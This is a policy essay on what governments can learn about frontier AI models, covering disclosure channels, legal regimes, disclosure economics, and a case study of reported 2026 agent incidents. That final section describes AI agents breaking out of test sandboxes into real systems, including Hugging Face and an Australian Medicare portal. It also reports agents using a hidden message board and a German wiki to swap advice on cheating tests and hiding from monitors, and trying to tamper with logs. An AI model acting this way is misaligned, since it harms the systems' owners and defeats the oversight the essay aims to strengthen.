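# What governments can find out about frontier AI models: channels, legal force and catastrophic risk

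## What developers know and governments do not

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and translate a contract. When a developer connects a model to tools such as a web browser, it becomes an AI agent, which can work through a long task on a computer with little human help. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train frontier models. These frontier developers know far more than any government about what their models can do and how they behave.

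Governments know less than developers partly because most AI computing power and most new AI PhDs are in the private sector. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reports that the private sector has nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into it. But even a government with plenty of experts would know less, because a model exists inside the company for a long time before anyone outside has access to it.

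### A model's life inside the company

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning vast amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the first stage of training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Engineers measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, in floating-point operations (FLOP), written as a power of ten such as 10^26. At this point the developer knows that a large run is under way, how big it is and what dangerous material it removed from the data. Outsiders usually know none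 of this, and companies have a commercial reason to keep it secret, because news of a run long before release is useful to competitors.

Post-training turns the raw model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the outputs the developer wants and penalises the others. The score may reflect people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. They therefore see the intermediate versions, including any that cheated on a task, and know what they changed in response. An outsider who examines only the finished model cannot tell whether a bad behaviour never arose or the developer trained it away.

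Developers also test and study versions of their models that the public never gets. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how developers often keep "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Testing such a version shows what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. Someone who makes the same dangerous requests to the released version will mostly get refusals.

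Companies also use their models internally, before release or without releasing them at all. Kwon and Casper list permissions that no customer would have, such as reading the company's private code, launching training runs and directing other AI systems. Much of what outsiders know about this stage comes from what companies choose to disclose. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's statements that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's own development, and that the Mythos Preview version raised their productivity fourfold on average. They also list questions that a developer ought to answer, such as how long models run without human steering, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tested if the model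 can fool the systems that monitor it. A developer can answer these questions from its own records or by investigating, while a government has to ask the developer.

Once a model is released, outsiders can learn something about it from user complaints, independent research, press coverage and competitors' comparisons. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces no such signals, so information leaves the company only when the company discloses it. They contrast this with American nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, whose makers must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing. Even after an AI model is released, usually only the developer has full records of how people use it.

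Developers' own knowledge is limited too. Bengio and colleagues note that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that the inner workings of models are still poorly understood. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. So a government that received everything a developer knew would still have an incomplete picture, and an outsider with good access can sometimes find things the developer missed.

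### Tail risk, and why a clean record proves little

Most of what a developer knows concerns ordinary performance. Governments worry more about tail risk: a low-probability outcome with very large harm.

For example, a model might give a novice laboratory guidance for making a biological weapon that would otherwise have to come from a specialist. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule this out, according to Bengio and colleagues. It remains hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining and handling materials still holds novices back.

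Another risk is an autonomous cyberattack, in which an AI agent finds flaws in software, writes code to exploit them and moves through other people's systems without a human directing each step. In one competition, an agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and in 2026 agents broke into outside systems while being tested.

Loss of control, the most contested of the three examples, means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for this. Their judgement predates the 2026 incidents.

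Regulators of ordinary products rely on reports of failures in use. If a brake fails in one car in ten thousand, the reports eventually show a pattern and the maker recalls the cars. This method needs many small failures, and a tail risk may produce none before the first disaster.

If each use of a model carries the same small probability p of a catastrophe, independently of every other use, the chance of n clean uses in a row is (1 − p)^n. This falls below 5 per cent only when p is greater than about 3/n, so 10,000 clean test runs rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above roughly 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were one in ten million, 10,000 test runs would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing even one catastrophe, while a service with 100 million uses would produce about ten.

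The calculation is generous because it assumes that tests resemble real use. Attackers search for a request that works rather than choosing requests at random. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and find loopholes in the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the specific settings of the test. The record also starts again, at least in part, with each new model. And a spotless public record for the released version is weak evidence about a helpful-only version with access to the company's servers.

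### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting policy problem the evidence dilemma. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, addressed it in *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues.

A legislature that acts early may entrench bad rules. For example, a law that used training compute as its only measure of a model's power would have missed part of the progress of 2025, when gains came increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer while they answered. But waiting for conclusive data may leave serious risks unaddressed, and for tail risks that data may come only from the catastrophe itself.

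Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first outlined as "trust but verify". Companies hold much of the expertise, so they design their own risk management, on condition that they disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies verify the companies' claims, and the evidence informs later rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, puts this approach into practice. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, meaning written rules for measuring and managing severe risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from internal use of their models, by default every three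 months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

California has relied on AI developers' own accounts more than it has checked them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offered no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. Kwon and Casper likewise found that the state receives summaries of risk assessments but not the underlying test data. To address the lack of verification, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026, one setting standards for independent verification organisations and the other creating a registry of AI evaluators (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*,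 2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both bills, identified a remaining weakness in that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they judge.

The Carnegie report acknowledges that California must strengthen its evaluation system and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. (One of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI, which suggests that the pool of experts is small.) "Trust but verify" seems sensible where harms are small and people can learn from each one. Against tail risk, it depends on the evidence available before any disaster: test results, employees' concerns, and near misses, meaning events that could have caused severe harm but did not.

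### Publication, disclosure and authority

Debates about AI transparency often conflate publication, disclosure and authority, though each can exist without the others. Publication makes information available to everyone, usually through a model card, a document in which the developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Disclosure gives information to a government, often in confidence. Authority is a government's power to act on what it learns, for instance by delaying a release or ordering a fix.

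Publication alone works poorly for the gravest risks, because developers often have good reason to withhold the most useful details. Charnock and colleagues observe that describing safeguards publicly could help adversaries, or a misaligned model, evade them. They propose that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. What a government can find out therefore depends mainly on what developers disclose.

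A government can learn about a model without gaining authority over it. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers may give the federal government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify based only on advanced cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only for its biological capabilities would not qualify. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. A separate proposal would make testing by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) mandatory, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026)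 noted that CAISI still could not block a release, and that developers could proceed if the tests ran past a deadline.

Hatheway argues, fairly, that review without consequence is not meaningful oversight, but disclosure is still useful. A government that learns early of a model's hacking abilities can fix its own systems before others get the model. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute patches.

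Governments can also have legal authority but lack the information to use it. A federal bill of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators request code, data and model weights. Kwon and Casper object that regulators would first have to know which company to ask, and they would have no sign of a system used only inside a company. A government can even exercise authority before it publishes the rules. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the Trump administration's framework, still unpublished that October, as a "de facto" licensing system. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. This claim comes from an advocacy group and is hard to check without the framework's text.

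### The channels and the main regimes

Information about a model can reach a government by several channels:

- Notice: a developer tells an authority that a training run has begun or that an unreleased model exists.
- Filed reports: a developer sends a regulator its model cards, safety frameworks or risk assessments.
- Pre-deployment testing: a government body examines the model itself before release.
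- Incident reports: a developer reports an event that has already happened.
- Whistleblowing: an employee tells an authority what the company has not.
- Requests for information: an authority formally demands documents or answers.
- China's filing system: providers file algorithms and generative AI services with the state.

Some of these channels are statutory, meaning the law requires disclosure and penalises refusal, while others are voluntary and the developer may end them. The statutory channels include the European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice, for which Kwon and Casper list detailed model reports when a model enters the market and serious-incident reports throughout its life.

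The United States has no equivalent federal statute. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes several bipartisan bills that would require audits, incident reports and testing before release, none of which had become law by November 2026. Federal officials work through the voluntary framework and a White House accord with six companies, which agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has also told AI companies to report incidents.

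Some states have gone further. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to register with the state and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and imposes similar duties. It also requires independent audits, which Tam says begin in 2028.

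Approaches elsewhere differ widely. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by agreement with their developers. China requires providers of public-facing generative AI services that could sway public opinion to file with the authorities. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets safety duties for models above a compute threshold. Japan's 2025 AI law asks companies to cooperate and sets no penalties. Australia chose in late 2025 to rely on existing laws and a new AI safety institute.

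## When a disclosure tells a government about catastrophic risk

A government can receive information through any of these channels and still get no warning of a catastrophe. A developer could file every required document about a harmless model while a more dangerous one ran inside the company. The test of a channel is what the government would learn through it about the dangerous model, if one existed.

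### Four tests of a channel

**Coverage** is whether the channel applies to the dangerous model at all. The cyber-only trigger in Executive Order 14409 does not cover biological dangers, and a duty that begins at release does not cover a model that the company keeps for itself.

**Timing** is whether the information arrives before harm is possible. Harm can become possible well before release, since a model that directs other AI systems on a company's servers could do damage there. A report of a disaster comes too late to prevent it, though it can help a government prevent another. A report of a near miss can warn a government before a disaster happens.

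**Candour** is whether the developer has to disclose what it would rather keep private. Developers have a commercial reason to advertise that a model is very good at finding software flaws, because customers will pay for that skill, but no such reason to announce that a model fooled their monitoring system. Voluntary disclosure may therefore work better for dangerous capabilities than for failures of control.

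**Checkability** is whether the state can verify what it receives. It might do so by repeating a test, reading the logs or questioning the engineers. California's officials see only summaries of risk assessments, so they can confirm that a summary exists but can do little to check whether it is right.

A channel that fails the coverage test gives no information about the dangerous model, however well it does on the other tests. Other failures are easier to repair by combining channels. For example, an employee's complaint can expose a misleading report, and a government laboratory can repeat a developer's test.

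### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers below illustrate how much a government should learn from a report of danger, or from the lack of one. They are invented and don't measure real models.

Suppose that 5 per cent of new frontier models are dangerous, and that developers mistakenly report danger for 5 per cent of the safe ones. For a dangerous model, the chance of a report, r, is the chance d that the developer detects the danger multiplied by the chance c that it discloses what it has detected:

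r = d × c

"Silence" here means that no warning reaches the government. A long filed report that mentions no serious danger counts as silence too.

Imagine 10,000 models, of which 500 are dangerous and 9,500 are safe. The safe ones produce 475 false reports and 9,025 silences. The results for a good channel (r = 90 per cent) and a poor one (r = 20 per cent) are:

| | r = 90% | r = 20% |
|---|---|---|
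| Dangerous models with a report | 450 | 100 |
| Dangerous models with silence | 50 | 400 |
| Chance of danger after a report | 450 / (450 + 475) ≈ 49% | 100 / (100 + 475) ≈ 17% |
| Chance of danger after silence | 50 / (50 + 9,025) ≈ 0.55% | 400 / (400 + 9,025) ≈ 4.2% |

In the poor channel, a report still raises the government's estimate of the danger from 5 per cent to 17, but the absence of a report barely lowers it. A government can therefore learn a lot from a warning that comes through a weak channel, but it should take almost no reassurance from hearing nothing. Even in the good channel, the chance of danger when no report comes is about 1 in 180, which is high if the harm is a pandemic.

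A government also has to guess r, the probability that its channel reports a danger that exists. If officials believed r was 90 per cent when it was really 20, they would underestimate the probability of danger nearly eightfold whenever the channel reported nothing.

The two parts of r call for different remedies. Suppose that developers detect half of all dangers and disclose 40 per cent of what they detect, which gives r = 20 per cent. A law that made them disclose everything they detect would raise r only to 50 per cent, and the probability of danger after silence would still be about 2.7 per cent (250 / 9,275). Raising r further would require better tests. The government learns equally little from the silence of a developer that detects a fifth of dangers and discloses them all as from the silence of one that detects every danger and discloses a fifth.

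### Why silence might be enough

There is a well-known argument in economics that governments need not compel disclosure at all, because a firm that stays silent gives itself away.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing, or something vague like "at least six", but may not lie. A seller with seven apples would do better to say "at least seven", so buyers conclude that "at least six" means exactly six. By the same reasoning, if the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller discloses the true number even when it is low. Economists call this unravelling, because the best sellers disclose first, then the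 next best, until only the worst have any reason to stay silent.

Grossman deliberately picked a hard case, a seller with no competitors and no repeat customers. If even this seller cannot mislead buyers, a law against lying would seem to be enough, without a further law requiring disclosure.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result in what he called a persuasion game, and he named a regulated firm facing a regulator as one example of it. His proof is short. Let θ be the product's quality, x the seller's data and r(x) the report that the seller chooses to make (a different r from the one above). The seller could always reveal everything, so it will choose another report only if that leaves the buyer with at least as high an estimate of quality:

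E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x

But a buyer who understands the seller's strategy is right on average, so both sides of the inequality have the same average, E[θ]. If the buyer's estimate were above the true value in some cases and never below it, its average would be higher. The two sides must therefore be equal in every case, and the seller conceals nothing that matters to the buyer.

For frontier AI, the government takes the buyer's place, and the developer wants freedom to train and release its models where the seller wanted a high price. The argument then needs all of these premises:

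- The government knows that the developer holds the facts.
- Disclosure is cheap, and the government can verify it.
- The government reads silence as bad news.
- The government can respond in a way that costs the developer something.

### Developers who may not know

Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. A government usually can't be sure that a developer has found a model's dangers.

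Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied a similar problem in company accounts, where managers are reluctant to release facts such as earnings forecasts. *Certification Design with Common Values* gives the general form of his result, which is that if some sellers have no information about their goods, sellers of low-quality goods can conceal what they know and pass for uninformed. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* adds that the sellers who hide this way are those with sufficiently negative information. This is a problem for tail risk, because the worst findings are the most likely to stay hidden.

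The invented numbers illustrate how hard it is to tell developers who are concealing a danger from other silent developers. If developers detect half of the 500 dangerous models and disclose 40 per cent of what they detect, they conceal 150 known dangers. They miss another 250, and 9,025 safe models produce no report. Of the 9,425 models with no report, only 150, or 1.6 per cent, involve concealment. A government that assumed every silent developer was concealing a danger would nearly always be wrong, and it could not keep up that policy for long.

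If a developer must disclose the dangers it finds but need not look for any, it has an incentive to test less, since it can do so legally and will have less to disclose. A disclosure duty therefore needs to be paired with a testing duty, so that a developer cannot avoid disclosure by failing to test.

### Costs and missing data

Grossman assumed that sellers could disclose at negligible cost. When disclosure costs something, a seller discloses only if the higher price covers the expense, so sellers below some level of quality stay quiet.

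Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is socially optimal, and that governments should if anything subsidise sales without disclosure. He found no support for mandatory disclosure, so his paper should not be cited in favour of AI reporting laws. He also urged caution because his results seemed to depend on special features of his model, particularly the assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent their goods. He was studying the quality of products on a market, whereas the victims of an AI catastrophe could include millions of people who never bought anything from the developer. The developer's prices will mostly fail to reflect the value of, for example, a warning that lets a hospital patch its computers in time.

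AI developers need staff and computing power to test models thoroughly. A confidential channel to a government keeps secrets from competitors and attackers, but the developer may still have to delay a profitable model, which is the largest cost of bad news.

Board (2009), in *Competition and Disclosure*, showed that competitive pressure can undermine full disclosure even when disclosure is free, so that only high-quality firms choose to disclose. Grossman, by contrast, thought it obvious that good sellers would disclose wherever new firms could enter freely. In Board's setting, a legal duty to disclose can promote competition and benefit consumers at the firms' expense. A few rival AI developers look more like Board's market than like a single seller, but his argument is about consumers' gains and does not address catastrophe.

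Verifying a disclosure is even harder. Grossman distinguished claims that a third party can easily check, such as a diamond's weight, from claims like "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". A developer's statement that its safeguards are adequate is like the doctor's claim, while a score on a named test is more like the diamond's weight, because a government with access to the same model can repeat the test.

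Milgrom acknowledged that his result also requires the buyer to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". For AI, an authority would have to confirm that no engineer saw a worse result in an earlier version and that no stronger model exists inside the company. It cannot confirm either by only reading documents.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only k of the seller's N pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the seller always reports the k most favourable ones. The buyer correctly infers that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown, but doesn't learn how much worse it is. A small regulator with more material on each model than it can review is in much the same position. It can safely assume that the developer's unreported results are no more reassuring than those it reported, but it can't tell whether they are mildly disappointing or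 signs of catastrophe.

### How people read silence

Economists have long known that real sellers disclose less than the theory predicts. Why they do so is one of the main questions in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a research review by Dranove and Jin (2010).

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in the laboratory. A sender held private information and decided whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then acted on what they knew. The researchers also asked senders and receivers what they believed. If the theory were right, senders would have disclosed even unfavourable information, because receivers would have assumed the worst about anything withheld.

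Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least when they lacked repeated feedback.

Officials who study AI professionally may well be more suspicious than players in a laboratory game, but the condition about feedback is more troubling. A buyer of apples soon learns what an unlabelled box contains by opening it. A government that trusts a developer's silence about a tail risk may get no correction for years, because most silences are harmless and the models whose dangers go undisclosed may not have done any damage yet. Spot checks could supply some of the missing feedback. If inspectors regularly examined the files of silent developers, officials would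 learn how often those developers had withheld something serious, and could estimate r instead of guessing it.

A government's suspicion gives developers a reason to disclose only if the government can act on it. In the disclosure models, sellers who stay silent lose money because buyers who suspect the worst pay less or buy less. An agency that can neither delay a release nor restrict an AI model's use has no similar way to penalize silence, and a developer has no outside customers to lose for a model it uses only internally. Informal pressure may fill part of the gap. If the Trump administration does run the "de facto" licensing system that Conner describes, American developers have a stronger reason to disclose than the text of the executive order suggests.

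Unravelling should therefore reveal little about the catastrophic risks of frontier models, although it may lead developers to disclose good results that are easy to show and repeat.

### What voluntary channels do better

It doesn't follow that compulsion always beats cooperation. Voluntary channels have real advantages, and one of them is speed. A developer and a testing body can agree on access to a particular model and revise their plan when the model surprises them, while a legislature may need years to pass a law and as long again to amend it. (Voluntary arrangements can be slow as well: the framework under the executive order was still unpublished months after the signing.)

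People may also speak more freely when an admission carries no penalty. An engineer who is unsure whether a strange result matters can mention it to a government scientist by phone. If the same remark could lead to a fine, lawyers will want to review it first. Safe harbours, which protect people who make reports from some legal consequences, are meant to keep this openness within a statutory system.

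Penalties for failing to report can also make developers report too much. In the invented example, suppose nervous developers raise the rate of false reports from 5 to 20 per cent. With r still at 90 per cent, the chance of danger after a report falls from 49 per cent to about 19 (450 / 2,350). The chance after silence barely changes, at 0.65 per cent, so silence remains informative, but officials now have 2,350 reports to investigate instead of 925.

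Depth of access may be the best argument for cooperation. A statute usually lists documents a developer must hand over. Under a testing agreement, such as those the US government has signed with developers, company engineers can help officials run a helpful-only version of a model, explain an odd result and build a new test around it. This improves detection, which a duty to disclose cannot do alone. Suppose joint testing raises d to 90 per cent and the developer discloses 90 per cent of what turns up. Then r is 81 per cent, and the probability of danger when the developer reports nothing is about 1 per cent. It was 2.7 per cent under the law that compelled full disclosure from developers who detect only half of all dangers.

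But the voluntary figure depends on c staying high when the news is bad. A developer that shares results on ten harmless models has shown little about what it would do with a dangerous one, and c concerns only the dangerous ones. If c fell to 20 per cent whenever a finding threatened a major release, r would drop to 18 per cent, and the probability of danger when the government hears nothing would again be more than 4 per cent. The developer's record of cooperation could then falsely reassure the government.

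The advantages of cooperation are therefore a good reason to keep voluntary testing, but not to rely on it alone. A statute could require a minimum level of access and disclosure, and developers and testers could agree on more.

### From statute to promise

Between a legal duty and a mere promise there are intermediate forms, and they differ in what happens when a developer stops cooperating.

| Legal form | What holds the developer to it | If the developer stops |
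|---|---|---|
| Statutory duty | A law with a penalty | An authority can seek the penalty |
| Code of practice that helps to prove compliance | A law in the background, which the code makes easier to satisfy | The developer must prove compliance some other way |
| Signed agreement | The terms, and the wish to keep a useful relationship | The government may lose its access |
| Public promise | Reputation | Critics can object, if they find out |

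A code of practice is the least familiar of these. Developers choose whether to sign the European Union's code, for example, but the AI Act binds them either way. Following the code is one way to show that they comply with the Act.

A developer can rewrite a public promise whenever it becomes inconvenient, but laws against deception may apply if the company says one thing and does another. Grossman assumed this kind of law against lying. It penalises false statements but does not oblige a developer to make any statement.

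A stronger legal form mainly makes disclosures more candid. It doesn't guarantee that they cover the relevant risks, arrive in time or can be checked. A government may get less warning from a statute that requires only a summary, months after release, than from a signed agreement that lets its scientists examine the model beforehand. A penalty also matters only if someone can discover the breach, which again depends on verification.

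One regime can also mix several forms. In California, the law requires developers to publish a safety framework, but they decide most of its contents. A regulator can penalise a developer for not publishing a framework, but will find it much harder to object that the developer chose the wrong tests.

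## How governments learned of the 2026 agent incidents

In 2026 at least four frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) acknowledged that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*. The known damage was limited, but a government would want to hear early about near misses in which an AI agent breaks into outside systems without being told to. The dates show how early governments heard about these incidents.

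### The victim that noticed first

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's agents, which were taking a test of hacking ability in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents began reaching the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally and never intended to release.

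OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, but staff did not yet connect it with the break-in. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drew this account from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

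Parts of OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. In May, agents in training began leaving one another messages in a shared software store. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and noticed other agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the board again. The on-call responders advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the software store had crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI shut the store down, reported a flaw to the software's maker, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

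OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time, and concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. A report to a government on 5 July would have come six days before the attack on Hugging Face. Whether OpenAI "knew" of a danger by 5 July depends on whose knowledge counts, because several employees each knew part of what had happened but nobody had combined what they knew.

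### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar events in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The search began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

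Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company whose test environment the models were using. In the most serious of the three incidents, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a company's live data and carried on after recognising that the company was real. In another, a newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

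Anthropic contacted Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed the intrusions. Without the search, these incidents might well have stayed unknown, even to Anthropic.

### An email to a public inbox

The Australian case is the best documented because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI notified the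 Australian government on 10 September.

The government whose portal was breached was notified 83 days after the breach. OpenAI apparently did not find the incident for up to 54 of those days. It then knew about the incident for at least 29 days without telling that government. Better monitoring would shorten the time to discovery, and a reporting deadline would shorten the time from discovery to notice.

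The notice then went astray. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived. So the Australian government had the information for more than a week before the officials best placed to judge what it meant knew about it. (OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its first message.)

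Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York, and the news reached Australians on 24 September. He criticised OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

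### What outsiders brought to light

OpenAI did not announce every incident it knew about. For about two months in the spring, its agents used DseWiki, a nearly dormant German programming wiki, to swap advice on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective documented more than 15,000 edits by the agents. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had written about it.

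The date when OpenAI first knew of the activity remains disputed. The Nightingale researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI web addresses came to the wiki, and inferred that staff had discovered it and intervened. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say in its statement when it found out.

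OpenAI said it had not disclosed the wiki incident because it had handled it as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, and the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the attack on Hugging Face had gone through OpenAI's ordinary procedure for security breaches. The explanation is plausible but worrying, because agents that coordinate to evade their monitors are strong evidence about loss of control, and this approach made OpenAI less likely to disclose such evidence than a minor security breach.

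Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a test in May. This also came out through the press, in the *Wall Street Journal*, and Google then confirmed it in September. Meta disclosed its own incident in August. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites. It has not been established when the developers found out about these three cases, or when and how they first told a government.

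### What each government heard before the public

European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before publishing, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials gave no dates, but the developers' chronologies narrow them down. On 20 July OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack, and it announced this the next day, so it must have told the Commission on one of those two days. Anthropic must have told the Commission between 23 and 30 July. The Commission therefore knew at most a week before the public did, and it learned of Anthropic's incidents roughly three months after the earliest break-in.

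The officials described these contacts as bilateral and said they would see whether a more formal follow-up was needed. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies by mid-October. The Commission did receive an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki. A spokesperson confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when the report had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The public record therefore does not show whether OpenAI reported the wiki on its own initiative or after journalists began asking about it.

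Much less is clear about what the US and UK governments were told. Anthropic's post mentions notices to Irregular, the affected organisations and the operators of a software registry, but none to a government. OpenAI's account of its initial response covers its dealings with affected companies and names no American or British authority. These omissions don't show that the companies told neither government, since the Commission says both companies briefed it. CAISI or AISI could have heard privately through their testing work.

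According to Nolan, US Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. This is only Ryan's account, but if it is accurate, lawmakers who had asked OpenAI directly about other incidents learned of the wiki from Reuters. In September, members of a Senate subcommittee also sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, questions about the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

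### The independent investigations

Most of these facts come from the developers. The main outside check is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examines the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried out the investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their analysis is 91 pages long and OpenAI's report is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

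According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used the unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, in some cases by trying to tamper with logs. For a government worried about loss of control, this behaviour matters more than the damage to Hugging Face. It became public five weeks after the first announcement.

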